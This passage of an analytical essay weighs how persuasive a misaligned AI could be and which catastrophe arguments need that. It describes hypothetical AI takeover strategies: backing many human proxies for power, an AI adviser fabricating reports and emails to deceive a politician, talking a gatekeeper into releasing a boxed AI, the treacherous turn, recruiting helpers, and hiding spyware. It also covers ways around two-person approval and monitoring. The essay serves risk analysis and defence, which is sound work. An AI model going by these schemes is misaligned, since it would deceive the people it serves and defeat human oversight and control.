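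### Backing many human proxies

If circumstances matter so much, an AI could back many potential leaders as its proxies and wait for circumstances that let one of them take over a country. The essay reports a debate in which its writer proposed this to a friend. The friend thought the market for power was mostly efficient, so nobody could count on finding an easy way to seize it. The friend also said that a computer can be hacked suddenly, but people notice strange events and push back. The writer answered that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte had succeeded anyway. The writer expects an AI to have much faster routes to power, and offers this one as a lower bound on what slightly superhuman persuasion could achieve.

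One objection is that those leaders were lucky, and nobody can plan to be lucky. The writer replies that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI can wait for years too. It could also help to destabilise a country, as much of Leninism teaches people to do. AI may cause a crisis anyway by putting many people out of work. The writer also argues that Lenin and Hitler were unusually open about wanting power and wrote about their plans years in advance. Such ambition is far more common among dictators than among the public, which the writer takes as evidence that they succeeded partly by aiming for power.

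This last argument is weak. Ticket holders are also far more common among lottery winners than among the public, but that doesn't make the lottery a game of skill. Ambition could likewise be something a person needs to have any chance of success. The plan still works if luck dominates, though, because an AI can make many attempts.

The AI can also give more help to proxies that do well early, whereas a lottery player can't put more money on a ticket that has started to win. Suppose a rise to power has three stages, and an ambitious unknown has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each. One proxy then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and with 200 unconnected proxies the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. About 20 of the 200 will get through the first stage. If the AI concentrates its help on them, and this doubles their chances at each later stage, the chance of at least one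 success rises to about 55%.

These invented numbers depend on the optimistic assumption that each proxy's chance of success is independent of the others'. Proxies in one country compete for the same office, and those waiting for the same crisis will all miss their chance if it doesn't come. If a journalist discovers that an AI is secretly backing one of them, people will start looking for the others, which is the kind of reaction the friend predicted. Rival politicians may also have AI advisers.

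The plan doesn't require the AI to be very persuasive. An ambitious politician needs little persuading to accept a brilliant strategist who works for free. Most of the difficult persuasion comes later, when the politician has to win over the public, and the AI helps with speeches and plans. The harder problem is getting the politician to keep obeying the AI once in office. The writer suggests that AI surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates, but the AI would have to keep the dictator as its own subordinate, even though the dictator has an army.

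The writer also considers what an AI could do with a smaller number of well-placed people. The suggested first targets are the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create. A commenter imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that gets several talented people attached to it and helps them work together. Five slightly above-average people with different skills could achieve a lot if they all trusted the same intermediary. But the commenter has noticed that the young security experts and engineers who would be most useful seem surprisingly resistant to this kind of attachment. If this one person's impression is right, the people who are easiest to recruit may often not be the most useful.

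### The trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), a forum post, argues that by the time a powerful AI wants to mislead people, it will usually be in their interest to believe what it tells them. A recruiter or a cult leader, by contrast, has to win over people who have some reason to be wary. The post argues that people who worry about AI persuasion are therefore wrong to picture a salesman. It is about an AI that outperforms humans at every remote job, as in a tabletop exercise from the AI 2027 project, which forecasts very rapid AI progress.

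The main example is a busy politician whose AI is trying to make her distrust a longtime aide. She once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. Her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, her approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping her recover. Now it tells her that the aide is secretly undermining her.

Over the next month, several sources seem to confirm the accusation. Her chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work and leaves much of his job to his own AI. A think-tank report with compelling graphs appears to show that his foreign policy advice has been consistently bad, but an AI fabricated the report. She gets many emails from constituents who want action on the issue he told her to ignore, and some of the emails are fake. When she asks the AI for evidence in his favour, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available.

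None of this requires the AI to be eloquent. Its influence comes mainly from four sources:

- The AI has often been right when she doubted it, so one more surprising claim doesn't stand out.
- It controls much of what she reads, because it summarises documents and decides what deserves her attention. It can leave out a rebuttal or summarise it unfairly.
- Her colleagues use AI too, so people she trusts repeat its claims and treat it as an authority.
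- Distrust is costly. If she checks everything the AI tells her, she will work more slowly than rivals who don't.

The AI can also repeat a claim many times, present it as good for the official's re-election and fit it to what she already believes. It may not have to lie, since it can choose which true facts to show her. The writer thinks that actively verifying claims is the hardest defence to get around, but expects most officials not to do it.

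Even a careful reasoner could fall for this if she doesn't know where her information comes from. The accusation reaches the politician from the AI and from six other sources that all trace back to the AI. Suppose she starts with a 5% suspicion of the aide, and thinks each source is twice as likely to report disloyalty if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the seven sources were independent, she should raise her estimate to about 87%. If they all repeat one source, she should raise it only to about 10%.

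A game about rapid AI progress offers some evidence that distrusting AI puts people at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz, who played the role of OpenAI, concluded that all the players would delegate to the AIs as long as the AIs appeared helpful and aligned. Anyone who refused would lose to those who didn't, unless everyone could agree to refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, designed the game, so it isn't independent of the exercise behind the politician's story. Jones and Bergen also expect that people may come to trust AI systems and defer to them, and they worry that companies will sell advertisers control over the systems' biases. An AI adviser could then mislead people without being misaligned.

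Officials already believe what AI systems tell them without checking it. One commenter on the politician's story describes a British police force that banned Israeli fans from a football match. The force cited an earlier visit by the team, but the visit never happened and an AI had made it up. People found that mistake and the chief of police apologised, whereas in the politician's case the AI would be trying to stop anyone from finding the mistake.

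The writer doesn't expect others to correct the politician in time, citing tobacco executives, who maintained for years that smoking was safe. The public did eventually learn the truth, but the politician will decide about her aide within weeks. A rival AI might expose the lie sooner, but the writer worries that it might collude with the first AI, lack access to the evidence, or leave the politician so confused that she simply picks one of them to trust. A practical weakness of the scheme is that separate copies of the AI have to coordinate their stories, so the writer recommends that governments avoid giving them a large shared memory.

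The writer claims that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, but expressly doesn't claim that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The mechanism suggests why there would be a limit. People trust the AI because most of what it tells them turns out to be true, so each false claim they catch makes them less likely to believe the next one. It is safest for the AI to lie rarely, and about things that people can't easily check, such as an aide's loyalty. On the earlier grid, this is the intermediate claim that an AI could persuade almost anyone, but only of some things, and it holds only for people who rely on the AI.

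### Whether this counts as persuasion

One commenter objected that the post isn't really about persuasion. The commenter said that technical advisers are often biased too, and may exaggerate the threats they study. They have a lot of influence, but the commenter wouldn't call them extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers couldn't.

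The writer thought that many smaller decisions, such as decisions to distrust particular advisers, could add up to a catastrophe, but had no particular one in mind. Human advisers have done limited damage because each could influence only a few decision-makers, who still judged for themselves whom to believe. An AI would be both assistant and adviser, and would take over much of that judging. The commenter accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to such an AI on every question of strategy, but preferred to call this the problem of making trustworthy AI advisers. The danger comes from the AI's competence and depends little on its persuasiveness.

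Under the wide definition of persuasion, the AI does persuade the politician, but the commenter is right about the cause. An ordinarily eloquent human aide with the same record and control over her reading could probably turn her against a colleague too. However, no human aide could hold that position in thousands of offices at once.

The label matters because it affects which tests and defences people choose. A researcher who measures how well an AI argues with strangers will learn little about this danger, because the AI has no track record with them and doesn't control what they read. The politician needs training in resisting clever arguments less than she needs at least one source of information that doesn't depend on the AI.

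## The case that persuasion has a low ceiling

An AI that can't count on people's trust has to rely on eloquence, and people who hold the low-ceiling view think eloquence would achieve very little, however intelligent the AI was. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting or persuasion. By persuasion they mean getting people to act against their own interests, so an AI could win more debates than a human champion without proving them wrong.

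### Ten words

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, granted in a podcast interview with Caplan that manipulation has limits, though he said nobody knows exactly where they lie. Caplan replied that no ten words could make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way". Wiblin agreed, and turned to the worry that AIs could outnumber us.

Caplan didn't say how words persuade, but he probably meant that they act on what the listener already believes and wants. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ ten-word strings, but none of them is likely to give a contented man a reason to die.

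A single sentence can still make someone risk death. Many parents would run into a fire if they were told "Your daughter is trapped in the burning house next door," and a lie would work just as well if they could see smoke. But the sentence works only because parents already want to save their children. This fits the intermediate claim that an AI could persuade almost anyone, but only to do some things.

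Longer messages can do more, as Caplan's career suggests. He wrote *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* and has run Twitter polls asking how many children he has talked people into having. The answers add up to hundreds, and he wouldn't be surprised if the true number were over 1,000. Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant, put the chance that the book had tipped his decision to have a child at 10% or 20%. Caplan also thinks a psychologically normal person who follows a very biased news source for long enough will find it very hard not to absorb its views. So he accepts that words can change people's lives, and his denial about ten words does little to weaken the strong claim, which allows far more than ten.

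Wiblin had found the decision to have children a close call, though, and a sceptic can build a better argument on that. A salesman who is good at selling cars to people who want one gets almost nowhere with people who don't. Suppose a brilliant persuader multiplies the odds of a yes by ten. Someone who was undecided goes from a 50% chance of agreeing to 91%, but someone with a one in a million chance only goes to about one in 100,000. To get that person to 99%, the persuader would have to multiply the odds by about 100 million. An AI could therefore be far better than any human at persuading undecided people, as the weak claim requires, and still almost never persuade people who firmly refuse. This is a serious problem for the strong claim, which has to cover requests that people firmly reject.

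### A narrow channel

The writer who proposed the ladder of persuasive ability described earlier has a more general reason for doubt: intelligence can't always make up for a lack of information or available actions. A chess program far better than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. An AI limited to 500 words would similarly struggle to talk a man into killing his grandmother, though with legs and a gun it could easily kill her itself. Caplan makes a similar point about biological weapons. He says that most production needs many different inputs, and that better ideas can't replace the laboratory.

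How much this matters depends on the size of the handicap, since the same chess program would still win if it lost only a pawn. Text limits both what the AI can do to the engineer and what it can learn about her. The author compares the second limit to attacking a computer through its screen and keyboard. A Linux machine and a Windows machine can display the same pixels and accept the same inputs, but an attack designed for one will generally fail on the other. An attacker who can't tell which system is running has to rely on crude methods that work on both. With a person, one such method might be offering £1 million.

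Some rough numbers help to show what this rules out. If the engineer types 1,000 words, she gives away about 6,000 bits of information, at roughly one bit per character. Her brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the transcript can't come close to specifying how they are arranged. But sorting people into 100 types takes fewer than seven bits, and the author doubts that going beyond about 100 profiles would make persuasion much more effective. The channel is therefore too narrow to supply the detailed brain model that Oldhand took for granted, but wide enough for the AI to choose a suitable pitch. (Whether even a perfect model would let anyone predict what she will do is a separate question.)

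The argument is only weak evidence against the weak claim, because a human negotiator who types to the engineer has the same handicap. If both chess players lose half their pieces, the better one still usually wins. The AI might do worse than a human who can meet her in person, so the comparison should specify the channel. Believers in the strong claim have to reply that people will widen the channel by giving the AI a voice, a camera and months of conversation. That may well happen with ordinary products, but the developer of a boxed AI can refuse to allow it.

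The AI is also at a disadvantage because the engineer knows she is talking to a machine. According to a popular story, early cinema audiences crouched in their seats when a grainy train came towards them. Film technology is far better now, but audiences don't run for the exits, because they know they are in a cinema. Similarly, the author's mother can get him to send her flowers on Mother's Day, while an AI can't, because she will be sad if he doesn't and he can just close his laptop on the AI. He thinks it is much easier to copy what something does than to make a copy nobody can tell from the original. Anyone can print money for a board game, but a counterfeiter has to reproduce many details of a real banknote.

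However, pretending to be human is easier over text, because the impersonator only has to write the right words. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, mentions research on AI systems that pass as human in extended conversations. The engineer guarding an AI knows it is a machine, but a lonely person who gets messages from a stranger may not know whether the stranger is human.

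### People check what they are told

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are well defended against persuasion, even by human strangers. His book *Not Born Yesterday* argues that "evolution makes gullibility maladaptive", as quoted in the New York Journal of Books review. Ancestors who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit, so evolution favoured people who weigh up who is speaking and whether the message makes sense. Mercier calls the resulting mental mechanisms open vigilance, because they guard against harmful beliefs but still let people change their minds when given good evidence. His page about the book, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, says that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion by preachers, politicians and advertisers "fail miserably".

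Mercier argues that advertising often sells things without really persuading anyone. Many brands of toothpaste are practically identical, so a buyer loses nothing by choosing a brand with an appealing advert. Even a small shift in sales can be worth a fortune to the company. He thinks it is much harder to persuade people of something that conflicts with their views or plans, and that doing so takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments" (quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*).

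Mercier admits that he once gave €20 to a con man in the street, a respectable-looking man who said he was a doctor and needed a taxi because he had lost his wallet. Mercier explains this by comparing it with the crimes of Samuel Thompson, the first person to be called a con man, who worked in New York and Philadelphia around 1850. Thompson would greet strangers like old acquaintances, complain that people no longer trusted each other, and bet that the strangers wouldn't trust him with their watches. Some handed them over without fully believing him, because they were afraid of making a scene.

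This explanation defends Mercier's thesis about belief, but it doesn't help the owner of the watch. An AI could likewise get an engineer to connect a cable even if the engineer didn't believe its story. The reviewer thinks such cases show why manipulation is common. He adds that people readily believe claims that suit them, and that vigilance has led manipulators to develop more elaborate tricks. As an example, he cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh's argument that competition among shamans produces ever more impressive performances.

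An AI could persuade people in the ways that Mercier says do work. The politician's AI adviser had built up trust over years and demonstrated its expertise, and an AI that knows far more than any human should also be able to find more arguments that are sound. If Mercier is right, an unfamiliar AI making an outrageous request will fail with most people, which counts heavily against the strong claim. But he gives no reason to doubt that AI can beat humans at earning trust or arguing well, so he doesn't refute the weak claim.

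### What election campaigns achieve

American election campaigns give the best evidence on whether mass persuasion works, because they spend heavily on it and some let researchers choose at random whom to contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising. In general elections, contact during the last two months raised a candidate's share of the vote among the people contacted by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Their best guess is that a campaign persuades about 1 in 800 of the voters it contacts, and the most optimistic figure they consider reasonable is 1 in 175.

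Few existing studies measured face-to-face conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman added nine studies with Working America, a canvassing organisation. Voters first filled in a long survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them and delivered either a political pitch or an unrelated message. The researchers compared the two groups using only people who had answered the door, since they may differ from people who don't. Six estimates of the pitches' effect, measured in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, again averaged almost exactly zero.

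Rival campaigns cancelling each other out doesn't explain this result. An opponent's adverts could offset a campaign's effect on the whole electorate, but not the difference between the groups, because the opponent didn't know which voters were in which group.

The canvassers were also competent, since the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. Kalla and Broockman think this worked because primary voters can't choose by party label. By the end of a general election campaign, most people know which party they support and have already heard all the information they are likely to remember. Contact many months before a general election can also work, but the effect fades. In Ohio, canvassing in late August 2016 increased support for the Democratic Senate candidate, but the gain had disappeared by election day, and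 the same canvassing closer to the election had no detectable effect.

One objection is that these were human campaigns with short scripts, and Kalla and Broockman themselves say that better messages may be possible. Better targeting may help too. Working America ran early experiments to find which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting without the experiments. They warn in the full paper that the evidence for such gains rests on stronger assumptions than the experiments do and could be a fluke. If the gain is real, though, an AI that talks to millions of people could run such experiments continually.

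Unlike the channel argument, this evidence puts some pressure on the weak claim. If voters have already made up their minds, an AI may have no advantage over human canvassers because neither can change them. But this applies only to one kind of request, and the 11 points in Philadelphia show that people can respond very differently to another. The results are consistent with an AI being better than humans only where persuasion is possible. They are harder to reconcile with the strong claim. Voting for the other party requires almost no sacrifice, so if voters can't be persuaded to do that, anyone who believes the strong claim has to explain why an AI could get people to do far worse things.

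Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments but expects them to have less influence elsewhere. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting people's attention is harder, and changing a view they have already formed is harder still. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but voters can ignore one. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will easily sway elections, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could persuade an engineer acting as its gatekeeper, whose job may include reading what it writes.

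### Evolution has had a head start

Mercier's evolutionary argument is about listeners, but a commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes one about speakers. Being persuasive has probably helped people survive and have children for a very long time, while proving theorems hasn't. Evolution should therefore have brought human persuasion much closer to the best possible level than human mathematics, leaving machines less room to surpass us at persuasion. The commenter guesses that superhuman mathematics will arrive long before superhuman persuasion, unless AI is already improving itself explosively by then.

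Research on persuasion has added little to the abilities humans evolved. The psychologist B. F. Skinner expected advances in behavioural science to make Hitler-like control over populations widespread, but the science turned out to be too hard.

One commenter was unsure about the argument, because language models can already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court and persuasive comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Another replied that people on that forum expect careful reasoning, which is a different skill from raw persuasion. The first agreed, and said that language models seem to be doing something quite unlike what Charles Manson did to build a cult.

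A long history of selection for persuasion doesn't mean a machine can't do better, though. Humans have been evolving to run for far longer than they have been evolving to talk, yet a motorcycle is faster than any human because engineers could use wheels and petrol. An AI can likewise draw on millions of past conversations, more than any person could remember. Listeners also evolved to resist only the persuaders they met. A taste for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce, and food companies now profit from it. Our defences against a smooth-talking neighbour may also fail against something that never gets tired or loses its temper.

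So the argument is mainly about timing, and AI systems have already beaten expert humans in text conversation. The argument has more force against the strong claim. Humans have been trying to influence each other for thousands of generations, and if people had a root password that let others control them, anyone who found even part of it would have gained enormous power. Believers can answer that the password might be too complicated for a human to find or use. That is possible, but then they can't cite the successes of con men and prophets as evidence that it exists.

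### Societies adapt

One argument for a low ceiling is that people become warier when they hear about a new persuasive trick, whereas a software flaw stays open until someone patches it.

Suppose a new trick works on 2% of people at first, and its success rate halves every week as warnings spread. An AI that tries it on 1,000 people a week for ten weeks will fool about 40 people in total. If it contacts all 10,000 on the first afternoon, it will fool 200. Spreading warnings is therefore a much better defence against a slow campaign than against a sudden attack, and it works only if victims realise they were tricked and tell others.

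Even with plenty of warning, people can be very slow to adapt. Thompson used people's fear of insulting a respectable-looking stranger to take their watches in about 1850, and some 150 years later the same fear cost Mercier €20. A company can send a patch to a million computers overnight, but people can't fix a social instinct that way, partly because it is useful most of the time.

Society might also adapt by using the same technology. One commenter on the essay expects that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more people will compete for power and power will be spread more evenly. But the commenter also thinks the few people who own the most expensive machines might use them to dominate everyone else.

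This argument bears on both claims, because people might learn to discount AI persuaders until those persuaders do no better than human ones. But the weak claim could be true for years before that happened. The strong claim faces a more specific problem, because if the AI persuades one engineer to connect it and someone notices in time, the engineer's employer can require two people to approve the next connection.

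### Having something to offer

Much everyday persuasion is exchange. A car salesman can offer a ride in a cool car, an employer can offer money and status, and someone in a bar can offer romance. One suggestion, from the same source as the ladder, is that such offers may account for most of persuasion's effect. If so, an AI with nothing like this to offer would have limited power to persuade, however well it chose its words. We would also be overestimating the persuasive skill of successful people, because we credit their words with what their money or position achieved.

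The author also gives the best reply, that a very useful AI has a great deal to offer. Many people already seem to run their lives on advice from Claude, Anthropic's AI. An AI that could run a company or a government much better than humans would have a lot of power over people, even if it had no special talent for talking. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* goes further, arguing that an AI would win followers far more easily than human cult leaders do, because it would be like a god that answers prayers. Unlike a car ride, much of what an AI has to offer can be delivered through text, such as medical advice, working software or company on a bad night.

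But being useful gives an AI bargaining power only if it can withhold its help. The engineer's employer already gets the AI's work while the network cable is unplugged. If the AI refused to work until the engineer connected it, it would reveal that it wanted to get out, and the company might retrain it or shut it down. It would do better to keep helping and wait until people trusted its advice, as the politician's AI did.

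Giving someone real goods in exchange for cooperation isn't persuasion in the sense used here, so an AI that won everyone's cooperation this way could be dangerous without making the strong claim true. The exchange argument is therefore a good objection to the claim that communication alone is enough. It affects the weak claim only when the human has more to offer than the AI. For example, a recruiter with modest conversational skill and a real job offer might well get more cooperation from the engineer than an eloquent AI that can offer her nothing she doesn't already have.

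## Which version each catastrophe argument needs

An AI that couldn't persuade an engineer to connect it to a network might still find someone else who would, or escape through a software flaw. A low limit on AI persuasiveness would therefore defeat some arguments for AI catastrophe but barely weaken others. To tell which, we have to find the step in each argument where someone must come to believe or do something, then ask who that person is and how firmly they would otherwise refuse.

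### A sealed computer with one gatekeeper

The argument that confinement will fail has four steps. Developers build a superintelligence whose goals conflict with theirs. They confine it to an offline computer and make one engineer its gatekeeper. It persuades her to connect the computer to the internet. It then copies itself to other computers, and nobody can shut it down.

If the computer has no technical flaw, everything depends on the third step, which is about as hard as persuasion gets because the AI can't choose its target and has to ask the guard for the one thing she has promised to refuse. This is weaker than the strong claim, since an AI that could get almost any engineer to connect a cable might still be unable to get her to poison her family. But if confinement is hopeless no matter who the guard is, the AI must be able to get almost anyone to do something they have firmly decided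 against, which is very close to the strong claim.

If only the weak claim holds, confinement is risky but not hopeless. Suppose 100 companies each keep such an AI under one gatekeeper, and each gatekeeper independently has a 2% chance of giving in. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If every company instead requires two people to approve a release, and each still independently has a 2% chance of giving in, the chance that both do is 0.02², or 1 in 2,500. Across all 100 companies, the chance of at least one release is then about 4%.

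If each person gives in 95% of the time, both members of a pair give in about 90% of the time, and a company would have to require 77 people to agree before the chance of release fell below 2%. Institutional rules therefore help greatly against a weak persuader but little against a strong one. The AI-box games, in which some people released a human playing the AI, make an individual rate like 2% believable but give little reason to believe 95%.

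A single company can face the same problem over time. If it replaces its gatekeeper every month and each one has a 2% chance of giving in, the chance that one of them releases the AI within five years is about 70%.

All these figures assume that people decide independently, which colleagues usually don't. Suppose once one member of a pair agrees, the other trusts that judgement and agrees half the time. A pair then gives in 1% of the time, and the chance of at least one release among 100 pairs rises from 4% to about 63%. The AI doesn't have to persuade both people itself, because the first can persuade the second.

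Correlation between companies works differently. In the extreme case, where the same message works on all 100 single gatekeepers or on none of them, the chance of any release falls from 87% to 2%, but if one company releases its AI, they all do. A company can do little about this correlation, but it can choose two approvers who don't rely on each other's judgement and keep one of them from reading anything the AI writes.

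### Judging a superintelligence's arguments

A company that never lets its AI out may still want to use the AI's answers. Suppose it asks a superintelligence to design a safer successor. The engineers can't fully check the design, so they ask the AI to explain why the design is safe. The company builds it if a human judge or auditor decides the explanation is sound.

The judge is in a weaker position than the gatekeeper because her job is to be open to argument. If she rejected everything, the company would learn nothing from her. She also has no firm view for the AI to overcome, since she has never seen the design.

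Her verdict is useful only if she approves sound designs more often than unsound ones. Suppose the company starts 50% confident that a design is sound. If she approves 90% of sound designs and 30% of unsound ones, her approval should raise its confidence to 75%. If a more persuasive AI gets her to approve 50% of unsound designs, her approval should raise the company's confidence only to about 64%. If the strong claim is true, the AI can get nearly any judge to approve nearly any design, so the company learns almost nothing from her approval.

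If only the weak claim is true, the verdict is less reliable but still useful. The company can ask several judges who work separately, or slip in designs with known flaws to measure how often the judges miss them.

An opposing AI might help too. Two AIs that argue for opposite verdicts can't both persuade the same judge, so the strong claim can only be true of an AI without an equally persuasive opponent. But *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that exposing a lie may not always make people warier. An official who sees one AI catch another in a lie might dismiss the lie as an ordinary AI mistake.

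Another version of this argument doesn't involve persuasion. In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humans can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) are right. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, calls this a rather bold claim. But if it is true, judges will approve bad designs even when nobody is trying to mislead them, so a low limit on how persuasive AI can become won't help.

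### The treacherous turn

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about developers who have come to believe that their AI is safe, unlike the engineer guarding a sealed computer, who knows it may be dangerous. In a passage published separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines driverless vehicles and military robots that cause fewer accidents as they get smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers test a promising general AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and it behaves better as they raise its intelligence, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it turns on them without warning, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

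The Alignment Forum entry *Treacherous Turn* explains why an AI with bad goals might behave well for a long time. While the AI is weak, it gains more from cooperating with people than from fighting them, and they could shut it down or change its goals if they became suspicious. Once it is capable enough, it can take what it wants and resist any attempt to stop it.

The persuasion comes just before the release, when Bostrom's researchers have to believe that the AI is safe. They already want to believe it. Their field has worked towards this moment for decades, a large industry depends on it, and the people who predicted disaster have been wrong every time so far. The AI only has to avoid giving them a reason to change their minds, which is much easier than converting someone who disagrees. On the grid, the argument needs an AI that can influence almost anyone, but only on a question where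 they already lean its way.

Good behaviour also reassures everyone who sees it, so the AI doesn't need a model of any particular person's brain. But concealment is difficult too, because the AI has to get through a great many tests without slipping up, and eloquence won't hide a suspicious pattern from a program that is looking for one. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to check everything a more powerful AI writes and remembers for signs of malice.

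Persuasive skill matters again once somebody raises an alarm, because the AI might then have to persuade the team that a worrying test result was a harmless bug. A more persuasive AI could avoid being shut down despite stronger evidence against it. Bostrom also describes a case in which the AI doesn't need to avoid shutdown. If it expects its successor to have similar goals, it might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers shut it down, think they have learned something, and trust the next system more.

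This argument loses almost nothing if only the weak claim holds. It works even on the low-ceiling view, since human spies can hide their loyalties from watchful colleagues for years. The weak claim is also enough for an AI that still needs people to run the world for it. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that such an AI would use its talent for persuasion to convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once the robots could replace us. The first step would be easier because many people would be glad to hear that alignment was solved.

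### Bostrom's social manipulation superpower

Bostrom's book also gives persuasion a more active part. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he lists six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, or improving its own intelligence
- strategising
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
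- economic productivity, or making money

Social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support, and get people to do what it wants. The AI wouldn't need this ability from the start, because if it were good at AI research, it could give itself social skills later.

The takeover happens in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that gradually gets better at improving itself. The AI then takes over its own development and becomes far more intelligent, perhaps gaining all six superpowers. Next, it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and escaping if it has to. Finally, it acts openly, and may begin by killing the humans who could oppose it. Persuasion matters mainly during the secret preparation.

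Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A social manipulation superpower is therefore far more demanding than the weak claim, which compares the AI only with the best human. But it still differs from the strong claim, because it sets no minimum for how far the AI can sway anyone. Suppose all the world's negotiators, preachers and advertisers working together could get the engineer to connect the machine 1 time in 1,000. An AI that managed it 1 time in 50 would be 20 times as good, and would still nearly always fail.

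The summary quotes a broader objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom argues that a fairly small improvement in our ancestors' brains gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that much larger increases in brain size came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might compare to a human as an elephant does to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but not correspondingly more power. If he is right, an AI might understand people far better than we do and still be unable to get most of them to do what it wants.

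The plan relies less on the strong claim if the AI has other superpowers. If social manipulation were its only one, the AI would need to be able to persuade nearly everyone it met. With all six, it could escape by hacking if it couldn't talk its way out, and it could hire people it couldn't persuade. One member of the reading group suggested that the AI could use social manipulation to get human AI researchers to help it improve itself. That might not take much manipulation, since many of them already work on making AI more intelligent.

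### Recruiting willing helpers

An AI that needs a person to do physical work for it usually doesn't need a particular person. In Yudkowsky's classic takeover story, which *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* quotes, the AI works out how to design proteins that do what it wants and emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that sell DNA synthesis. It then needs "at least one human" on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool. Only fooling someone counts as persuasion in the sense used here, and the story still works if the AI can only pay.

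Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes recruitment on a larger scale. In his scenario, AIs win allies through manipulation, threats, and sometimes sincere promises to treat them better once AIs are in charge. The allies buy property and rent servers in their own names, so the authorities would struggle to tell that the buildings house an AI headquarters.

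The argument that an AI could recruit human helpers needs only the intermediate claim, that it could get some people to do almost anything, because the AI can approach many people and keep whoever says yes. Someone it has fooled may not know that the task is harmful, which makes them easier to persuade. Even if highly susceptible people are very rare, there can be many of them. For illustration, if one in 10,000 of 1.2 billion weekly chatbot users were highly susceptible, that would be 120,000 people.

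But the AI also has to find them. Suppose it can recognise every susceptible person from their conversations, and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Its list would have about 12 million people, only about 1 in 100 of them susceptible. If it asked them all for something alarming, many would refuse, and some would tell a journalist. It would do better to start with small, innocent favours and see who agreed. Most of the 120,000 susceptible people would also be of little use. If one in 1,000 had access to something valuable, such as a laboratory or a bank's computers, the AI would have 120 useful recruits. That might be enough, but it is a much smaller threat than 120,000 would be.

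The arithmetic also holds only if the misaligned AI talks to the public. An AI that can talk to only one engineer can't recruit this way, so restricting its contacts would prevent this kind of recruitment without making anyone harder to persuade. If the AI does talk to the public, the argument is nearly as strong under the weak claim as under the strong one. Most of the argument holds even on the low-ceiling view, because human cult leaders find followers too.

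### Influence over leaders

Heads of government and of AI companies are among the people with the most to offer an AI, and there are too few such people to recruit by trial and error. An AI could still influence them as a trusted adviser, like the one that tried to turn a politician against her aide. It would need persuasion only to get a leader to act on a false claim, and the leader would believe the claim mostly because of the AI's years of good advice.

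On the grid, this argument needs the AI to persuade almost anyone who depends on it, but only of some things. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts that an AI would need to persuade people of anything wilder. The argument would therefore be no weaker if the strong claim were false. It depends much more on whether leaders will rely on AI. As evidence that they will, the post notes that in January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised to put leading AI models on all of his department's networks, classified and unclassified.

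*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests what an AI could gain by winning over the head of an AI company. The company's models talk to close to a billion people, and they write code that runs almost everywhere, so they could put spyware in other people's systems. But even if the head is as easy to win over as the essay predicts, liking an AI is very different from agreeing to plant spyware. The head would probably refuse outright, so the AI would do better to hide the spyware in the code and tell nobody. The plan then depends on concealment, and the AI needs persuasion only to get the head to trust it with the work.

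Reliance on AI also weakens the two-person rule. Two officials who consult the same AI before approving a decision may look independent, but the same bad advice can mislead both.

### People who use persuasive AI for their own ends

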